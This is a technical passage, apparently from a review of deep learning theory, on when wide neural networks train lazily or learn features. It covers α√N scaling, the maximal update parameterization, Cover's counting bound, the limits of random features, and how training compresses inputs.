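These derivations are for one hidden layer. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, tested whether α√N also controls deeper networks. They varied the width N and the output scale α separately, with α covering 11 orders of magnitude. Their main networks had three hidden layers and sorted 10,000 images of clothing into two groups. For each setting, they trained 10 to 20 networks from different random starts. They subtracted each network's starting output so that training would work even with a very large α.

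The change in the tangent kernel followed a separate curve for each width when plotted against α, but the curves coincided when plotted against α√N. The test error curves also coincided after rescaling. The two regimes met where α was of order 1/√N, and around that point the change in the kernel was about as large as the initial kernel. In the lazy regime, the relative change fell in proportion to 1/(α√N). Once α√N reached about 1,000, the test error matched that of a network with its kernel frozen from the start.

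So widening a network at a fixed α makes it lazier, even when nothing else changes:

| Width N | Output scale α | α√N | Hidden movement, 1/(α√N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 units at α = 0.1 cuts the hidden movement by a factor of ten. Lowering α to 1/√N, which is 0.01 at the larger width, restores the movement. The last row has only 100 units but the same α√N as the second row. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the exact point where a network becomes lazy also depends on its data and architecture.

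Geiger and colleagues explain the boundary by comparing how long the hidden layers take to change with how long the network takes to fit its training data. With the step size adjusted for α, the inputs to the hidden units change at a rate of about 1/(α√N), so they need a time of about α√N to change substantially. A lazy network fits its training data in a time that depends on neither α nor N. If α√N is large, the network fits the data before its hidden layers change substantially. If α√N is small, the linear phase ends before the network has fitted the data, and the network can only finish by changing its hidden layers.

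The boundary also explained a puzzling result from Geiger and colleagues' earlier work. At a fixed α, averaging the outputs of several networks gave the lowest test error at some intermediate width, and wider networks did worse because widening moved them from feature learning into lazy training. When Geiger and colleagues held α√N fixed instead, the averaged networks did about equally well at every width. In these experiments, which regime generalized better depended on the architecture and the data.

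### Scaling a deep network

In a deep network, each layer, not just the output, can have its own multiplier and its own size of starting weights, and the step size can also depend on N. Yang and Hu studied what happens as N goes to infinity under every rule that sets these quantities to powers of N.

Some of the rules are useless. If the step size shrinks too slowly, the activities or outputs grow without limit, and Yang and Hu call the rule unstable. If it shrinks too fast, the function that the network computes never changes, and they call the rule trivial. For the remaining rules, the activity of the last hidden layer changes by order 1/N^r, where the exponent r follows from the rule. Yang and Hu proved that there are only two possibilities:

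- If r = 0, the last hidden layer keeps changing in the limit, and so does the table of similarities between its responses to different inputs. A readout trained on this layer can therefore benefit from earlier training.
- If r is greater than 0, the network's output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, as in the lazy regime.

The scaling with α = 1 has r = 1/2, and the mean-field scaling has r = 0. The division has to be proved, because one can imagine an infinitely wide network whose hidden layers don't change during training but whose output follows a more complicated law than a fixed kernel. The theorem rules this out, assuming a tanh or smoothed ReLU nonlinearity and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with width. At any finite width the transition between the regimes is gradual, since α√N can take any value. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) extended the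 classification to adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. With these methods too, pretraining is useless in the infinite-width limit without feature learning.

Most practitioners use PyTorch's default scaling, which Yang and Hu call the standard parameterization. A unit with n incoming connections gets random starting weights of size about 1/√n, and all layers share one step size η. As with one hidden layer, η has to shrink like 1/N, because the readout's update adds N terms of order η to the output. In a deep network, this small step size slows every hidden layer, which makes the network lazy. When a hidden layer receives input from another hidden layer, its error signal has the size of the readout weights, 1/√N, and its incoming activity contributes a sum over N units. Its activity therefore changes by order η × (1/√N) × N = η√N,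 which is 1/√N when η is 1/N.

Yang and Hu's remedy, the maximal update parameterization (μP), starts the readout at a smaller size and effectively gives each layer its own step size. For plain gradient descent, the two rules depend on width as follows:

| Weights | Starting size, standard | Step size, standard | Starting size, μP | Step size, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | 1/N | 1 | N |
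| Hidden layer to hidden layer | 1/√N | 1/N | 1/√N | 1 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/√N | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N |

The readout's step size is the same in both cases. Its smaller starting weights shrink the error signals in the hidden layers to order 1/N, but the larger step sizes there more than make up for this. In a hidden layer that receives input from another hidden layer, activity now changes by order 1 × (1/N) × N = 1, where the factors are the step size, the error signal and the number of inputs. The first hidden layer has a fixed number of inputs instead of N, so its step size must be of order N to produce the same change.

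Under μP, every layer of weights changes the activity it feeds into by an amount of order 1, and Yang and Hu proved that no other stable rule in their family achieves this. With one hidden layer, μP is the mean-field scaling. To check the step sizes, Yang and Hu trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with squared error. The largest step size that worked fell as 1/N under the standard parameterization and stayed constant under μP.

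### Do wide networks of different widths learn the same thing?

If μP networks approach a feature-learning limit as width grows, two sufficiently wide networks should learn nearly the same representation. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this on images and text in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They mostly trained on fresh data so that memorizing repeated examples would not affect the comparison.

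Wide enough networks had nearly identical loss curves and gave nearly the same outputs on individual test examples. Their hidden layers were also similar. In image networks, training moved the distribution of the units' inputs well away from the bell shape it had at random initialization, and the resulting shape was almost the same at every large width. In transformer language models, the attention matrices, which determine how much each word draws on the others, also converged as width increased.

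The width needed for this depended on the task. About 128 channels were enough for a full pass through CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images. ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, required about 512, and a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles required about 4,000. Engineers commonly use widths in these ranges. The agreement appeared under μP but not under the standard parameterization.

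On the harder tasks, however, narrow networks kept up with wide ones early in training and then fell behind, so the width needed to match the infinite-width limit grew with training time. Averaging many narrow networks removed the part of the shortfall caused by random variation between them, but the average still did worse than a single wide network, unlike in the experiments of Geiger and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since Geiger and colleagues used a small data set that all their networks could fit completely. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same images, gaps in training loss between widths remained even at the largest widths they tried.

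Vyas and colleagues used their widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one, so their results show that wide networks agree with each other, not that they converge to a computed limit. The results are still strong evidence that a wide network can learn features and that what it learns can be almost independent of its width.

### Are ordinary wide networks lazy?

Most networks don't use μP, and Yang and Hu proved that the standard parameterization is lazy in the infinite-width limit. Yet large networks trained this way do learn features. Chizat and colleagues explained this by arguing that, although networks with standard starting weights become lazy as all their layers widen without limit, the networks that perform well are still far from that limit.

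Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that this explanation is incomplete. It predicts that the best step size should shrink like 1/N as networks widen, but in practice the best step size shrinks more slowly, often like 1/√N, which theory had classed as unstable. They tested several ways in which finite width might make such steps safe. One possibility was that the weight changes gradually stop lining up with the activity they act on, which would weaken their effect on the output. In transformers trained for about 2,000 steps, this alignment declined somewhat but hardly depended on width.

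Their explanation is the loss function. Here is how much one step changes each part of a deep network under the standard parameterization:

| Step size | Output | Later hidden layers | First hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 1 | 1/√N | 1/N^(3/2) |
| 1/√N | √N | 1 | 1/N |

With the larger step size, the output grows without limit, consistent with the theory. Whether this ruins training depends on how it affects the error signal. With squared error, the signal is the target minus the output, so an output that is far too large causes an even larger correction, and training blows up. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss instead, which converts the outputs into probabilities. The error signal is then the target minus a probability, so it never exceeds 1 in size. If the output for a wrong class exceeds the output for the right class by 5, the error signal for the right class is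 0.993. If the gap grows to 50, the signal rises only to about 1.

Haas and colleagues call this range of step sizes controlled divergence. For networks with at least two hidden layers, it runs from just above 1/N up to 1/√N. At the upper end, the later hidden layers change by order 1 at any width, so the network has an infinite-width limit that learns features, although the first hidden layer still hardly changes. With a single hidden layer, the range extends up to step sizes that don't shrink with width.

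The experiments used fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide on image data and transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters on text. With plain gradient descent, the largest workable step size shrank with width N, roughly as 1/√N for cross-entropy and as 1/N for squared error. Predictions of how the hidden layers would change were already accurate at a width of about 512. Squared error did much worse than cross-entropy under the standard parameterization but became competitive under μP, where it no longer prevents feature learning.

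The experiments used a single pass through the data. The rates also differ for Adam, because its updates depend little on the size of the gradient. With Adam, a step size of 1/N is enough to keep the later hidden layers changing at any width.

Yang and Hu's theorem still holds, but it assumes that the output stays bounded, and networks trained with cross-entropy at their best step size break that assumption. A very wide network under the standard parameterization should therefore be lazy when trained on squared error with plain gradient descent, but it can learn features in all but its first hidden layer when trained on cross-entropy with a well-tuned step size. Haas and colleagues expect many earlier conclusions about wide networks to change once researchers study these networks at their best step sizes.

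Readers therefore can't determine from width alone whether a network was lazy, because that also depends on the output scale, the starting weights, the step size and the loss. Measuring how much the network changes during training is safer, for example by comparing the kernel before and after training, as Geiger and colleagues did, or counting how many ReLU units still respond to the same inputs, as Chizat and colleagues did.

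## Why can a narrow network not rely on random features?

A readout on N random features has only N adjustable weights. This limits how many examples it can fit and which functions it can approximate. If a task exceeds these limits, a network can solve it only by changing its hidden layer.

### How many examples can a readout fit?

If the hidden weights stay fixed, fitting m training examples exactly means solving m linear equations for N readout weights, one per hidden unit. If m is at most N and the examples' hidden activity patterns are linearly independent, a solution exists for any targets. With more examples than hidden units, a solution exists only for special sets of targets.

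Sorting examples into two classes is easier, because only the sign of the output has to be right. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how much easier. Assume that the activity patterns are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. Of the 2^m ways to label m examples, a readout can then produce exactly

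$$C(m,N)=2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{m-1}{k}$$

The proof adds one example at a time. Every labeling that the readout can produce on the first m examples extends to the new example with at least one sign. Both signs are possible exactly when some readout gives the old labels and an output of zero on the new example, because a tiny adjustment can then make that output positive or negative. Fixing the output at zero removes one of the N degrees of freedom, so C(m, N−1) labelings can be extended with both signs. Therefore C(m+1, N) = C(m, N) + C(m, N−1), and the formula follows. Cover and Efron trace the underlying theorem to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

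With four hidden units, a readout can produce all 16 labelings of four examples, 30 of the 32 labelings of five, and 128 of the 256 labelings of eight. The share is always exactly half when m = 2N. In wide layers, it falls steeply around that point:

| Examples, with N = 1,000 | Share of labelings a readout can produce |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 1,900 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 50% |
| 2,100 | 1.5% |

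A readout can therefore fit arbitrary numbers on about N examples and random binary labels on about 2N.

Real labels usually need far fewer features than random labels. Random labels put two nearly identical images in opposite classes half the time, and the readout has to separate them using tiny differences in activity. With real labels, a readout that classifies one image correctly will usually classify similar images correctly too. If 60,000 images formed 500 tight clusters, each with a single label, the readout would have to separate roughly 500 clusters instead of 60,000 images.

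Cover's formula leaves this out because it depends only on the number of examples and features. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) extends it by counting only the labelings that give all variants of an input the same label. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) derives counts for data that vary along far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. For a particular data set, though, the most direct way to find the width needed is to measure it.

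### Frozen and trained hidden layers on real images

*Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nam, Mingard and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with frozen and trained hidden layers, varying the width of the last hidden layer. A five-layer convolutional network could fit all of MNIST with a width of 20 when every layer was trained, but needed at least 1,000 when the hidden layers were frozen. Even 1,000 is far below the 30,000 or so features needed, by Cover's count, to fit random binary labels on MNIST's 60,000 training images.

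CIFAR-10 required much wider frozen layers. Nam and colleagues estimated the necessary width at roughly the number of training images, 50,000, but in their experiments about 10,000 features were enough for networks with two or five layers. A frozen ten-layer network reached only about 70% training accuracy even at the largest width they tried. Trained versions of two standard networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, could fit the same images with very narrow final layers.

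Training can also change the hidden layer when fitting the data doesn't require it. At a width of 1,024, the MNIST network could fit its training data with the hidden layer either frozen or trained. The frozen version used all 1,024 features, while the trained version came to rely on about ten, one for each digit.

Nam and colleagues also tried to make a narrow network lazy. They trained a fully connected network with 256 units per layer on 10,000 MNIST images and multiplied its output by 100, which should have been enough for lazy training according to the boundary Geiger and colleagues found. When they froze the hidden layers, the network fitted only 85% of the images. When they trained the hidden layers with the large multiplier, the output drew on about 19 effective features, compared with 72 in the frozen network, so the representation had still changed considerably. Nam and colleagues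 argue that the change was unavoidable because no readout on the starting features could fit all the images.

Some change was unavoidable, though it may not have needed to be large. The network's first layer has about 200,000 weights, so with a large enough output scale, the network could in principle fit its data with tangent features, through tiny weight changes that hardly alter its representation. A network can therefore be too narrow for random features but wide enough for lazy training.

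### Which functions can random features imitate?

Random features may also be unable to approximate the target function, however much training data is available. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, begin with a linear target in d dimensions and a hidden layer of random linear units. If there are at most d/2 units, the best readout almost certainly leaves at least a quarter of the target's variance unexplained. With N units, the readout can only combine N random directions, which on average capture a fraction N/d of the target's variance. In Lillicrap and colleagues' task, which has 30 inputs and 20 hidden units, a frozen random hidden layer would leave about a third of the variance unexplained. Ten trained units could fit the target perfectly, because it has only ten outputs.

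Yehudai and Shamir's main theorem is about imitating a single ReLU neuron. To get the mean squared error down to 1/50, the number of random features multiplied by the largest readout weight must be at least

$$\frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d. Either the number of features or the size of the weights has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The features can be the units of a deep random network, so adding more random layers doesn't help.

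The proof combines about 6d² ReLU neurons into a wave that rises and falls many times across the range of the inputs. A wave in a random direction has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance, including the random features. If random features could approximate every ReLU neuron without needing a huge number of them or very large weights, the sum of those approximations would approximate the wave, which is impossible given that low correlation.

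However, the theorem is about an extreme neuron with a weight vector of length d³, so its output rises very steeply. For neurons with less steep outputs, the proof works only if the approximation must be more accurate. The constant c is also unspecified, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many features a network with 100 inputs would need.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what a readout on N random features can fit, assuming unlimited data and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. If N is well above d^k but well below d^(k+1), the readout can fit the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k or lower, and essentially nothing else.

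The reason is similar to the one for linear targets. The number of different products of k inputs grows like d^k, and random features are spread over all of them. With 100 inputs, there are 5,050 squares and pairwise products and 171,700 cubic products. The theorem gives these orders of magnitude for d = 100:

| Highest degree to capture | Random features needed | Units needed with tangent features |
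|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 100 | a few |
| 2 (quadratic) | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 (cubic) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Tangent features need fewer units than random features because each unit supplies d of them, one per input. For the same number of adjustable weights, they can capture no more than random features can. But at the same width they can capture more, so a lazy network with 1,000 units and 100 inputs could learn quadratic functions that the same network with frozen hidden weights could not.

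A trained hidden layer can do much better when the target depends on only a few directions. The simplest case is a ridge function, which depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum. If the function's shape matches the network's nonlinearity, a single neuron can represent it exactly for any number of inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on a single neuron learns such a function efficiently.

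For example, suppose the target is a single ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and a threshold of zero. With 100 inputs and 1,000 random features, the readout captures only the neuron's linear part, which leaves about 27% of its variance unexplained. With well over 10,000 features, the readout also captures the quadratic part, which leaves about 3% unexplained. So random features can approximate one ordinary ReLU neuron fairly well, but only if there are thousands of them.

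In simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues used a quadratic target that added the squares of half the inputs and subtracted the squares of the rest. A readout on random features did no better than guessing a constant. For a cubic target, they tried fixed hidden units that each responded to a single input instead of a random mixture of inputs. A readout on these units did much better than a constant guess, because the target was a sum of functions of single inputs. A fixed hidden layer can therefore work well if its design suits the task. The image patches that Illing and colleagues gave their random networks probably helped for the same reason.

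Inputs spread evenly over a sphere are also a hard case for random features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the d² estimate for quadratic structure would be about 615,000 features. But the images vary mainly along far fewer directions, and Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the number of features needed may depend on the number of those directions rather than the number of pixels. This may partly explain why Nam and colleagues could fit MNIST with about 1,000 frozen features.

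### Random directions and learned directions

In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues show how training the hidden layer helps. The target is a quadratic function of d random inputs, each hidden unit squares the weighted sum of its inputs, and data are again unlimited. They compare training only the readout, fitting a linear model on tangent features, and fully training the hidden layer.

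Suppose there are 100 inputs and the target is the sum of squares along ten perpendicular directions, which need not line up with individual inputs. The formulas in the paper, which are exact only for large d, give these shares of unexplained variance:

| Hidden units | Random features | Tangent features | Trained hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 82% | 0% |
| 50 | 97% | 28% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0% | 0% |

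The tangent model can fit the target only along the random directions in its hidden layer. Fifty such directions span half the dimensions of the space, and they are unlikely to include the ten that the target depends on. A trained hidden layer turns toward the most important directions first, so ten units are enough. With five units, it would fit five of the ten directions and leave half the variance unexplained.

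For this problem, Ghorbani and colleagues proved that training with very small steps and fresh data reaches the best fit possible at that width. Training's advantage over tangent features disappears once there are as many hidden units as inputs, because random directions then cover the whole input space. They expect the advantage to last at larger widths for polynomials of higher degree.

### How much does training the hidden layer help as width grows?

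The quadratic example assumes unlimited data. With limited data, width also affects how well a network generalizes, and can do so even when the hidden layer is frozen. In *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) separated the two effects in linear networks.

This comparison used a Bayesian method instead of gradient descent. The method starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible weights, and keeps only the weights that fit the training data exactly. It then makes its prediction with a random draw from those weights. In the random-feature version, only the readout adapts to the data, while in the fully trained version all the layers do.

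Consider a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer and 80 training examples without noise. Suppose the prior is too broad, with a variance four times what would suit the target. Their formulas then give the following test errors, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1:

| Hidden units | Random features | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
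| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-feature network has its lowest error at 160 units. Its error grows without limit as the width approaches 80, where the readout has just enough weights to fit the 80 examples and those weights may have to be enormous. The fully trained network's error has no such peak and is lowest when the network is as narrow as possible.

These results depend on the prior. If the prior is too narrow, both kinds of network do best when they are as wide as possible. If it matches the target exactly and there is no noise, width makes no difference to the fully trained network, but random features still improve with width. Random features can work best at an intermediate width, whereas a fully trained network, when width matters, always does best as narrow or as wide as possible.

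The two kinds of network have nearly the same error at large widths. In this example, both have an error of about 1 − 48/N, and they differ by only about 320/N². With 1,000 units, the error is nearly 0.05 lower than in an infinitely wide network, but training the hidden layer accounts for a reduction of only about 0.0003. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also found that, at any fixed depth, the leading correction for finite width is the same whether or not the hidden layers are trained.

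Therefore, when a finite network beats an infinite one, researchers can't assume that feature learning is the reason. They would need to compare it with a random-feature network of the same width. The exact numbers won't apply to ordinary networks, since the analysis used linear networks, unstructured data and no gradient descent. The calculation for fully trained networks also relies on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, although numerical checks agreed with it well.

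### Can training find the features it needs?

The fact that a task requires a changed hidden layer doesn't guarantee that training will find the right change, or even that one exists.

The guarantees above cover two special cases, a single neuron and a quadratic target. For a smooth function of a few unknown directions, Ghorbani and colleagues note that a good network exists whose size doesn't grow with the number of inputs, but they knew of no general proof that gradient descent would find it. For some functions, under certain assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can find a good two-layer network, even when the input distribution is fully known.

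Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that a nonlinear model can sometimes fit more examples than it has weights, but such solutions are usually hard to compute and sensitive to noise.

If a narrow network solves a task that no readout on its starting features could solve, the learning rule must have changed the hidden layer in a useful way. Failure does not necessarily mean the rule is at fault, because small networks can be hard to train even with backpropagation.

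## What does a compressed representation look like, and can a wide network learn one?

When a narrow network solves a task that its random features could not, it has compressed the useful part of the input into a few units. A layer of 10,000 units can also compress its input strongly. The word "compressed" has three meanings, and only one concerns the number of units.

### Three meanings of "compressed"

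In the simplest sense, a compressed layer is one with few units, and measuring this only takes counting.

A layer of any width can also have few effective dimensions, meaning that its activity patterns for different inputs lie close to a curve, a surface or some other low-dimensional shape. One way to measure the dimension is to track how quickly the distance between neighboring patterns shrinks as inputs are added. On a shape with D dimensions, the typical distance falls as p^(−1/D), where p is the number of inputs. With 64 times as many inputs, it shrinks by a factor of 64 on a curve, 8 on a surface, and only 2 in six dimensions.

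Another common measure is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the activity along its principal components. It equals 5 if five directions share the variance equally. The two measures can disagree. For example, a sharply bent curve has one dimension but may spread its variance over many directions.

The remaining meaning is the one defined at the start, insensitivity to input directions that do not affect the label. Paccolat and colleagues measure it with an amplification factor:

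$$\Lambda=\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared hidden weight on informative inputs}}{\text{mean squared hidden weight on uninformative inputs}}}$$

Random starting weights give Λ = 1. A network with Λ = 100 responds about 100 times more strongly to a change in an informative input than to an equal change in an uninformative one.

Suppose the input has two numbers and only the first affects the label. Three possible hidden layers show how the measures come apart:

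| Hidden layer | Units | Effective dimensions | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit with weights (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random weights | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights (1, 0.01), with a different threshold for each unit | 10,000 | about 1 | 100 |

The single unit is the narrowest possible layer, but it responds identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which may have different labels. The last layer is wide and barely responds to the second number. Because its units switch on at different values of the first number, a readout can combine them into almost any function of that number.

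### How a wide network compresses its input

Paccolat and colleagues studied how training produces a layer of this kind. In their stripe task, each input is a list of d random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and the label depends only on the first number. The label is −1 if that number lies between −0.3 and about 1.19, and +1 otherwise, so the two labels are equally common. A linear classifier cannot solve the task because no single flat boundary separates the classes.

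The network had 10,000 ReLU units with adjustable thresholds. To get strong feature learning, they used the mean-field scaling and multiplied the output by one millionth. They subtracted the network's starting output and trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for any example where the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

Training begins with a compressing phase, during which the output is still tiny. Every example then has an error signal of the same size, so the units do not yet influence one another. The weight from input number j to hidden unit i changes at a rate

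$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt}\;\propto\;a_i\cdot\frac1p\sum_{\text{active }\mu}y_\mu\,x_{\mu j}$$

p is the number of training examples, y_μ is the label of example μ, and the sum runs over the examples that switch the unit on. The first input number is related to the label, so its average approaches a nonzero value as p grows. For the other input numbers, positive and negative terms cancel except for a random remainder of about 1/√p, which is about 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000.

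A unit that starts tilted toward an irrelevant input also gets a push along its tilt, because the tilt affects which examples switch it on. This push weakens, relative to the others, as the unit turns toward the first input. The unit's incoming and outgoing weights also make each other grow exponentially. The irrelevant weights eventually grow at the same exponential rate as the relevant one but are about √p times smaller, so the amplification factor levels off at a value proportional to √p.

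The phase must last long enough for this to happen. Its length grows with log(1/α), and the time needed to reach the plateau grows with log(p), so larger training sets need a smaller output scale.

By the end of the phase, the layer's 10,000 units have gathered around a few positions, so there are only a few kinds of unit. In a version of the task with two inputs, the theory predicted three positions, and the units in the simulation moved toward them.

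The fitting phase starts when the network's output has the right sign and size for some examples. These examples stop contributing to the updates, beginning with those farthest from the stripe's edges. The remaining examples pull the groups of units along the first input direction until the output changes sign in the right places. The amplification factor can still rise during this phase but stays of order √p. Eventually only a few examples still contribute, and the network overfits them, though this did not change the result much in the simulations.

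With either 5 or 10 inputs, the measured amplification factor grew as √p, so a hundred times more data made the network about ten times more selective. None of this requires a small number of hidden units, since the network had at least 1,000 times as many hidden units as inputs, and the theory describes the limit of infinite width.

### How much compression lowers the test error

In both regimes, the test error in the stripe task falls as a power of the number of training examples, p^(−β). For the lazy regime, Paccolat and colleagues took the exponent from their earlier analysis of kernel methods:

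$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{d}{3d-2}$$

The same analysis gives the benefit of compression. If one shrinks the irrelevant inputs by a factor Λ before training a kernel method, the error falls by a further factor of Λ^(−2(d−1)/(3d−2)). Setting Λ = √p turns this into p^(−(d−1)/(3d−2)), and adding the two exponents gives

$$\beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{d+(d-1)}{3d-2}=\frac{2d-1}{3d-2}$$

With 10 inputs, the exponents are 10/28 and 19/28. A hundredfold increase in data then cuts the error by a factor of about 5 in the lazy regime and about 23 with feature learning. Feature learning keeps its advantage as more irrelevant inputs are added, since the exponents approach 1/3 and 2/3 as d grows.

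The derivation assumes that feature learning helps mainly through compression. To check this, Paccolat and colleagues shrank the irrelevant inputs by the amount the feature-learning network would have, then trained a network on the rescaled data in the lazy regime. Its test error closely matched that of feature learning, so a lazy network can do nearly as well on this task when its inputs are already compressed.

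Compression is worth less when fewer directions are irrelevant. In a second task, the label depended on whether a point lay inside or outside a cylinder, so two of the three inputs mattered. A third test used a 16-layer convolutional network that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even. The exponents for the first two tasks are predictions that fit the simulations, and those for MNIST are measurements:

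| Task | Exponent, lazy | Exponent, feature learning | Error cut from 100 times more data, lazy | Error cut, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, 10 inputs | 0.36 | 0.68 | 5.2 times | 22.8 times |
| Cylinder, 3 inputs | 0.43 | 0.50 | 7.2 times | 10 times |
| Odd or even digits | about 0.3 | about 0.5 | about 4 times | about 10 times |

The amplification factor can't be computed for MNIST because nobody knows exactly which directions are irrelevant in an image of a digit, so Paccolat and colleagues looked at the tangent kernel instead. Before training, its ten leading eigenvectors had almost no relation to the labels. After training, most of the labels' projection onto the ten leading eigenvectors lay along the first one, as in the stripe task. A kernel method that used this final kernel and was trained on fresh data performed as well as the network.

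They also estimated the effective dimension of the last hidden layer from the distances between activity patterns, and got about 6. The raw images in common datasets have an effective dimension of 15 to 35. A plot of the layer's activity along its two main components looked almost like a single curve, which would have a dimension of 1, so the estimate of 6 may reflect the curve's thickness. These results are good evidence that a deep network reduces the dimension of real images, but only indirect evidence that it does so by ignoring irrelevant directions, as in the stripe task.

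### How thousands of units learn one structure

In the compressing phase, units reach their positions independently. Later they interact, but only through the shared error. Dmitry and Lauren illustrate this with an experiment in *Mean field sequence*. They trained a wide network on a task with two input numbers and plotted each hidden unit's two incoming weights as a point. The random starting weights formed a round cloud, but the trained weights formed a cloverleaf.

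They then trained 2,048 new units separately, each alongside the finished network. Together, these units formed the same cloverleaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. When the new units trained alongside a network that had not learned this structure, they did not match its shape. The structure is therefore a property of the population of units, and any single unit can be replaced.

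A population like this can carry out a specific algorithm. Dmitry and Lauren describe modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face. Researchers who analyzed a trained network of ordinary size found that it represented numbers as angles and added them with trigonometry. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel later derived the distribution of the hidden units' weights from a theory of infinitely wide networks with feature learning, and found the same trigonometric features. The two networks differ in some details of how they combine the angles. In known versions of the lazy regime, by contrast, networks only memorize the sums they have seen.

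### A theorem about finite and infinite width

Examples like modular addition leave open whether wide networks can learn everything that smaller ones can. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proved that in one setting they can, and that smaller networks can also learn everything that wide ones can.

The inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The theorem distinguishes polynomial quantities, which grow at most like a fixed power of d, from those that grow faster. With d = 100, d³ is a million, while there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs. A learner that needs a polynomial number of examples sees only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so it has to generalize.

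The network has a fixed depth and the mean-field scaling. Instead of gradient descent, it learns by a Bayesian method like the one Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used, except that a network with training errors stays possible and becomes exponentially less likely as its error grows. For any family of targets, one for each d, the following statements are then either all true or all false:

- An infinitely wide network learns the target from a polynomial number of random examples.
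- A network of some polynomial width learns it from a polynomial number of random examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error.

The last statement is only about what a network can represent, so the theorem implies that this learner can learn any function a moderately sized network can express. Lazy networks cannot learn all of these functions. For example, a small network can compute the parity of certain inputs, meaning whether the number of −1s among them is odd or even, but Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs that kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities.

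The proof uses a measure of how hard a target is, called its reduced entropy:

$$s=-\frac1N\log\Pr(\text{a network with random weights has error at most }\varepsilon)$$

taken in the limit of large N. If s = 2, a random network with 1,000 units is accurate with probability of roughly e^(−2000). That is hopelessly small, but the cost per unit stays the same as the network widens. The three statements hold exactly when this cost is polynomial in d.

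Vaintrob and Hänni show that a small accurate network implies a low cost by replacing each of its units with a group of copies. This leaves the average unchanged, as in the example of the four-unit network with 2,500 copies of each unit. The copies can be approximate. If the small network has W units per layer, at most d + W + 1 numbers per copy have to be close to their targets. The rest can stay random because they cancel within each group. The cost per unit therefore depends on d and W but not on N.

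In the opposite direction, we can approximate the infinite network by sampling its units at random. With one hidden layer, the infinite network's output is an average over its units, and a large random sample gives nearly the same average. Suppose each unit's contribution lies between −1 and 1. By the kind of bound that Rahimi and Recht used, a sample of about 15,000 units is then enough, with 99% probability, to match the infinite network to within 0.1 on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs at once. That is only about 14 times the roughly 1,000 units needed to match it equally well on a single input. The increase is this small because the chance of a large error on any one input falls exponentially with the number of sampled units.

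Deeper networks are harder to sample from, because each unit receives input from a whole layer that must also shrink. Vaintrob and Hänni split each layer's activity into directions with large and small variance. The variances add up to at most 1, so at most 100 directions can have a variance of 0.01 or more. The small network has to reproduce what the units learned along these directions. Along all the others, the proof replaces the learned activity with fresh random activity and shows that the output barely changes. Even an infinitely wide layer that has learned features therefore needs only a limited number of learned directions, and activity along the rest can be random, as it was before training.

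### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a bounded nonlinearity, such as tanh, so it does not cover the ordinary ReLU. It also assumes inputs of 1 and −1 that are all equally likely.

Depth is a more serious problem because the powers of d in the bounds grow with the number of layers. A bound of d¹⁰ already allows 10²⁰ units when d is 100. For deep networks, the result therefore holds in principle but doesn't help anyone choose a width. Even for shallow networks, "some polynomial width" may be far above the smallest width that can represent the target, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network with 20 units learns what one with 20,000 does.

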